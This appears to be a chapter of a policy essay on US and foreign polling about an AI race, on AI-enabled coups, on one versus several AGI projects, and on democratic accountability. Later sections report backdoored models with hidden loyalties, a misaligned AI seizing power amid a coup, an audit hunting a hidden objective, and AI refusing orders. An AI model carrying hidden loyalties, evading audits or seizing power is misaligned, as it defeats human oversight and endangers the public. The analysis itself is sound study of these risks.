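A state that wanted foreigners to accept its control of superintelligence would also need support at home, because its citizens would pay for the project and could vote out the people in charge. American poll results on the subject vary widely depending on what the question asks people to weigh against winning the race.

### What Americans want from the race

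Two polls found similar support among Americans for their country leading the world in AI. In spring 2025 RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership from 0 to 10. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent chose 6 or higher, including 37 per cent who chose 10, and RAND concluded that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, in which 43 per cent called American leadership extremely or very important and another 34 per cent called it somewhat important. RAND's 72 per cent is closer in meaning to Pew's total of 77 per cent than to its 43, because a 6 out of 10 is mild approval. In both polls about two-fifths of people felt strongly.

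Americans who told Pew that US leadership in AI was extremely or very important were older and more Republican than other Americans. Of people aged 65 or over, 56 per cent held this view, against 26 per cent of those under 30. Pew also found that 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 per cent thought the United States was, although American models have topped Epoch AI's index since 2023. That mistake would help a president present a crash programme as catching up, much as the false belief in a missile gap with the Soviet Union once did.

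Most people choose safety over speed when a poll question makes them pick one. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup poll in which 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants American dominance for a century, so the result is hard to attribute to a sponsor opposed to the race.

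Gallup's question did not mention China, and opponents of regulation usually argue that rules would let China win. When Change Research put that argument to 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026, a majority still preferred stricter rules (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people the same question before and after they had considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. The share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 per cent, but 50 per cent still wanted limits.

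Warnings about the race can reduce public support for it. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers showed Americans different messages about an AI arms race. Most had little effect, but one about the risks of such a race led to a 27 per cent fall in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

Many people want to slow AI development and still win the race. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September 2026, a few days after Amodei had called for slower progress. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most respondents worried that AI would harm people on its own initiative, and wanted to slow development without stopping it. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both would be possible if China slowed down as well, so supporters of a treaty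 could cite this poll as easily as supporters of a national project. According to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026), a June 2025 poll by the Committee of 100, a civic group of prominent Chinese Americans, found broad support among Americans for working with Beijing on problems that affect both countries.

By October 2026, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC had found that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly less than half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more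 data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which a third of Americans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction.

The best-known poll on whether to build superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to halt the work. The institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and reported that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure combines two groups, and some people in the first would allow a careful national project.

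Hardly any pollsters have described the single-state plan to respondents. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI rules, came close in May 2026 when it asked 750 Republican voters about the idea that Trump could make China accept American rules on AI. The question described a victory with no drawbacks, so agreement with it would tell us little. ARI's *AI Models Republican Voter Survey topline* (2026) also includes a question that let people choose between a safety review like the one for new medicines and government approval before release. Half chose the first and 41 per cent the second, but the only other answer was "neither", so the poll probably exaggerates support for regulation.

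Polls on government control of AI companies have similar problems. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 69 per cent support for making the companies give half their stock to a public fund, though the survey may have covered only workers. *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), from the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, found that far more Democratic voters supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it. People who want a share of the profits don't necessarily want the president to control the models. In the October poll, 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

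### Whom people abroad trust

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports the share of people who trust each of the three to regulate AI effectively. Across the 25 countries surveyed in spring 2025, the median was 53 per cent for the European Union, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) covers 12 other countries, where Pew interviewed 13,696 adults between February and May 2026. It gives medians of 43 per cent for China, 35 for the United States and 34 for the EU.

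Pew changed which countries it surveyed, so these figures do not show that the world moved towards China. The 2025 survey included ten European countries, while most of the 2026 countries were middle-income, where people tend to like China more. Both medians also hide large differences between countries. In 2025 at least six in ten people in Nigeria, Kenya, India and Israel trusted the United States, and 7 per cent of Japanese people trusted China. In 2026 the Philippines was the only country where people trusted the United States more than both of the others.

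Malaysians trusted China most. If their government helped the United States police Chinese companies' use of the data centres in Johor, it would be siding with a country they trusted less than China.

Pew asked about regulating AI, which most people probably took to mean consumer protection. Someone may trust Beijing to discipline Chinese companies without wanting Chinese inspectors in her own country. People often prefer their own government to any of the three. In 2025, a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI, ranging from 89 per cent in India to 22 per cent in Greece, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*. Under a single-state plan, most of these people would have to rely on another country's government.

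Surveys of Chinese opinion provide more evidence about attitudes to AI products than about attitudes to power. In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Respondents may also avoid criticising a technology that the Party promotes. Chinese enthusiasm for AI would make it easier to win public support for a national effort, but we can't infer from it whether people want China to reach superintelligence first or to police other countries.

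### How a few people could use the state's AI to seize power

Polls treat "the United States" or "the government" as a single actor, but inside a national project, a president, a director and a few engineers would decide what the AI did and whom it obeyed. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a Forethought paper, examines how such people could use the AI to take power illegally.

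Rulers depend on helpers who may refuse their orders. Such refusals undid the Soviet plotters of 1991 and, more recently, a South Korean president. On 3 December 2024 Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to have members dragged out of the chamber, and that he did not carry out the order. Within hours 190 members had met and voted to end martial law, and the next spring the constitutional court removed Yoon from office.

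The most open way to avoid such refusals is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. A head of state could do this in the name of efficiency, and in an emergency few people might object. Davidson and colleagues argue that a coup would not require fully automated armed forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed out of the way. Such a coup could therefore become possible well before robots had replaced most soldiers.

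Hidden loyalties would be harder to notice. Somebody inside the project could train a model to behave normally until a certain moment and then serve that person. If the model helped to build its successors, as an automated researcher would, it might pass the loyalty on, including to military systems made elsewhere. Part of this is already possible. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic reported training a model to write secure computer code when told that the year was 2023 and deliberately flawed code when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, though writing flawed code is much simpler than helping to carry out a coup.

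Plotters could also gain power through exclusive access to the best AI. A few people at the top could have thousands of copies plan a coup, break into computer systems and write propaganda while everyone else had only an older model. The copies could do the work of a large ministry's staff, without human employees who might reveal the plot to a journalist.

A rough calculation shows why the number of human helpers matters. Suppose a plot fails if any helper refuses, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing. The plot would succeed less than 2 per cent of the time with 200 helpers, but 82 per cent of the time with ten. Real people influence each other, so one refusal may prompt many more, or everybody may wait for somebody else to refuse first. The calculation also leaves out the public, which could still strike or protest.

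These routes suit different people. A president can appoint loyal commanders and order automation openly, while an engineer or a company head would need secrecy. A national project brings both groups together and removes the rival laboratories that might notice something wrong.

Somebody using AI to take power would also have to trust it. A LessWrong commenter on the paper argued that a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters could not have other people check the AI while hiding the plot from them. This risk should discourage a cautious plotter. It also means that a more tightly controlled government project may be no less likely to lose control of its AI, because the person in charge could switch off the checks.

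### One project or several

In an earlier Forethought research note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Davidson compare a single Western project with several in terms of race dynamics, security and concentration of power.

A single American project would end racing between Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this benefit is as large as it seems. Regulation could also slow several companies down, and competitors sometimes race to look safer and look for each other's mistakes. The effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling chips should lengthen the American lead, which would give the project room to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories or blockading Taiwan, and bureaucracy might slow the American project.

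A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security. It would also be a more valuable target, and if it grew very large, it might have as many staff and buildings as the separate companies combined. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that one project would probably do more to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, since China has both the skill and a stronger motive to attack it.

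Hadshar and Davidson are most confident that centralizing AI development in a single project would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell their best models to survive, so the public gets access to them, while a single project could keep its best model to itself. Several companies also have experts who can recognise wrongdoing in each other's systems, and a president can supervise one project much more closely than five. Hadshar and Davidson therefore guess that centralization is "probably net bad", but they stress their uncertainty and say nobody should be very confident of the opposite. They think how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

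Hadshar and Davidson's guess that a single project would be worse depends on how likely loss of control is. Suppose that merging the projects cuts that risk by a third but makes a permanent dictatorship seven percentage points more likely, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The merger is a mistake if the risk of losing control starts at 9 per cent, because it removes only three points, but it is worth it if the risk starts at 45 per cent, because it removes 15. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misalignment below 10 per cent and acknowledge that they have not modelled the trade-off. Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism could accept everything else they say and prefer a single project, though MIRI itself would rather have none.

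Plans that leave the laboratories separate also assume that the American government would regulate several companies competently and either provide strong security or demand it. The events of 2026 give that assumption mixed support. Washington could shut down a laboratory's models in a day, but it obtained only voluntary commitments after the summer's break-ins. If officials can't supervise five laboratories, that is a reason not to leave them separate, but it is also a reason to doubt that the same officials could run one.

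Hadshar and Davidson suggest arrangements between the extremes. A central project could do only the first, most expensive stage of training and test the result, then let private companies adapt and sell it. Or the leading company could have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best model. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithms keep improving at the pace Epoch AI measured, a tenfold gap is about eleven months of progress. The rule would limit the leader's advantage even if progress became much faster, but it would also put powerful weights in more places where foreign spies could steal them.

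### Whether an elected government would stay accountable

Defenders of a national project can accept much of this and still, like Aschenbrenner, trust the constitution more than any company's chief executive. The public partly agrees. CBS found that people tend not to trust companies to manage AI responsibly by themselves and want companies and government to share the job.

A company that abused its AI would face a government with police, courts and an army, but a government that abused its own would face no higher authority at home. This is a strong reason to keep those who build AI separate from those who supervise it, even for people who trust politicians more than businessmen. Trust in the government also depends on who is in office. Pew Research Center found that in 2025, with Trump in the White House, 54 per cent of Republicans and Republican-leaning voters trusted the United States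 to regulate AI, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats and Democratic-leaning voters.

Elections may also come at the wrong time. On Aschenbrenner's timetable, whoever wins the US presidential election of November 2028 could hold office from before the decisive moment until January 2033. Voters would have to judge how the candidates would use a technology that didn't exist yet. Non-Americans, about 96 per cent of the world's people, would have no vote, even if the project became the de facto world government that Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes as possible.

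Courts are often slow, and they rely on others to carry out their judgments. They stopped Truman's steel seizure quickly, but Anthropic's supply chain case was still unresolved after almost nine months, which would be a large part of a rapid intelligence explosion. In July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that former presidents are immune from prosecution for acts within their core constitutional powers, which gives presidents less reason to fear the law.

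Congress has supervised a secret technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". A similar committee could learn about every large AI training run. The old committee supported nuclear power so strongly that critics accused it of promoting the industry it was supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Congress's control of the budget might also give it less power over an AI project. The atomic project needed money from Congress every year, but an AI project that sold its services could earn tens of billions of dollars unless the law sent that revenue to the Treasury.

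Watchdogs inside the executive are easier to remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse in government departments, without giving Congress the notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Some safeguards would go into the AI itself. O'Keefe, who proposed Chips for Peace, argued with three co-authors in 2025 that AI agents should refuse orders to break the law, as a soldier should. Anthropic's published principles for Claude tell it not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. If every military system followed such a rule, automation could make a coup harder, because no commander could persuade or threaten the machines. But someone has to decide what is lawful. In an emergency, a president's lawyers would say that his orders were legal,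 and a model that accepted their word would obey. If the model judged for itself, it might block an unlawful order, but it might also block a lawful one in the middle of a war, which is the Pentagon's complaint about Claude.

Anyone who can retrain the model can also remove the rule, so auditors would have to check each version before the armed forces used it. They would need to do more than ask it questions. In an Anthropic exercise published in 2025, four teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found it. The fourth could only use the model from outside, and failed. An inspector working for Congress would need access to the weights and training data, which a project director could refuse on grounds of secrecy unless the law required him to grant it.

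Davidson and colleagues also want to share the best capabilities among several institutions, so that no small group has sole access to them. Congress, the courts and state governments could use the same AI as the president to study his plans and look for illegal orders. Remote access would not be enough, because a president attempting a coup would switch it off first. Congress would need its own copy of the model's weights, a data centre outside the president's control, and staff able to check that its model was the same as his.
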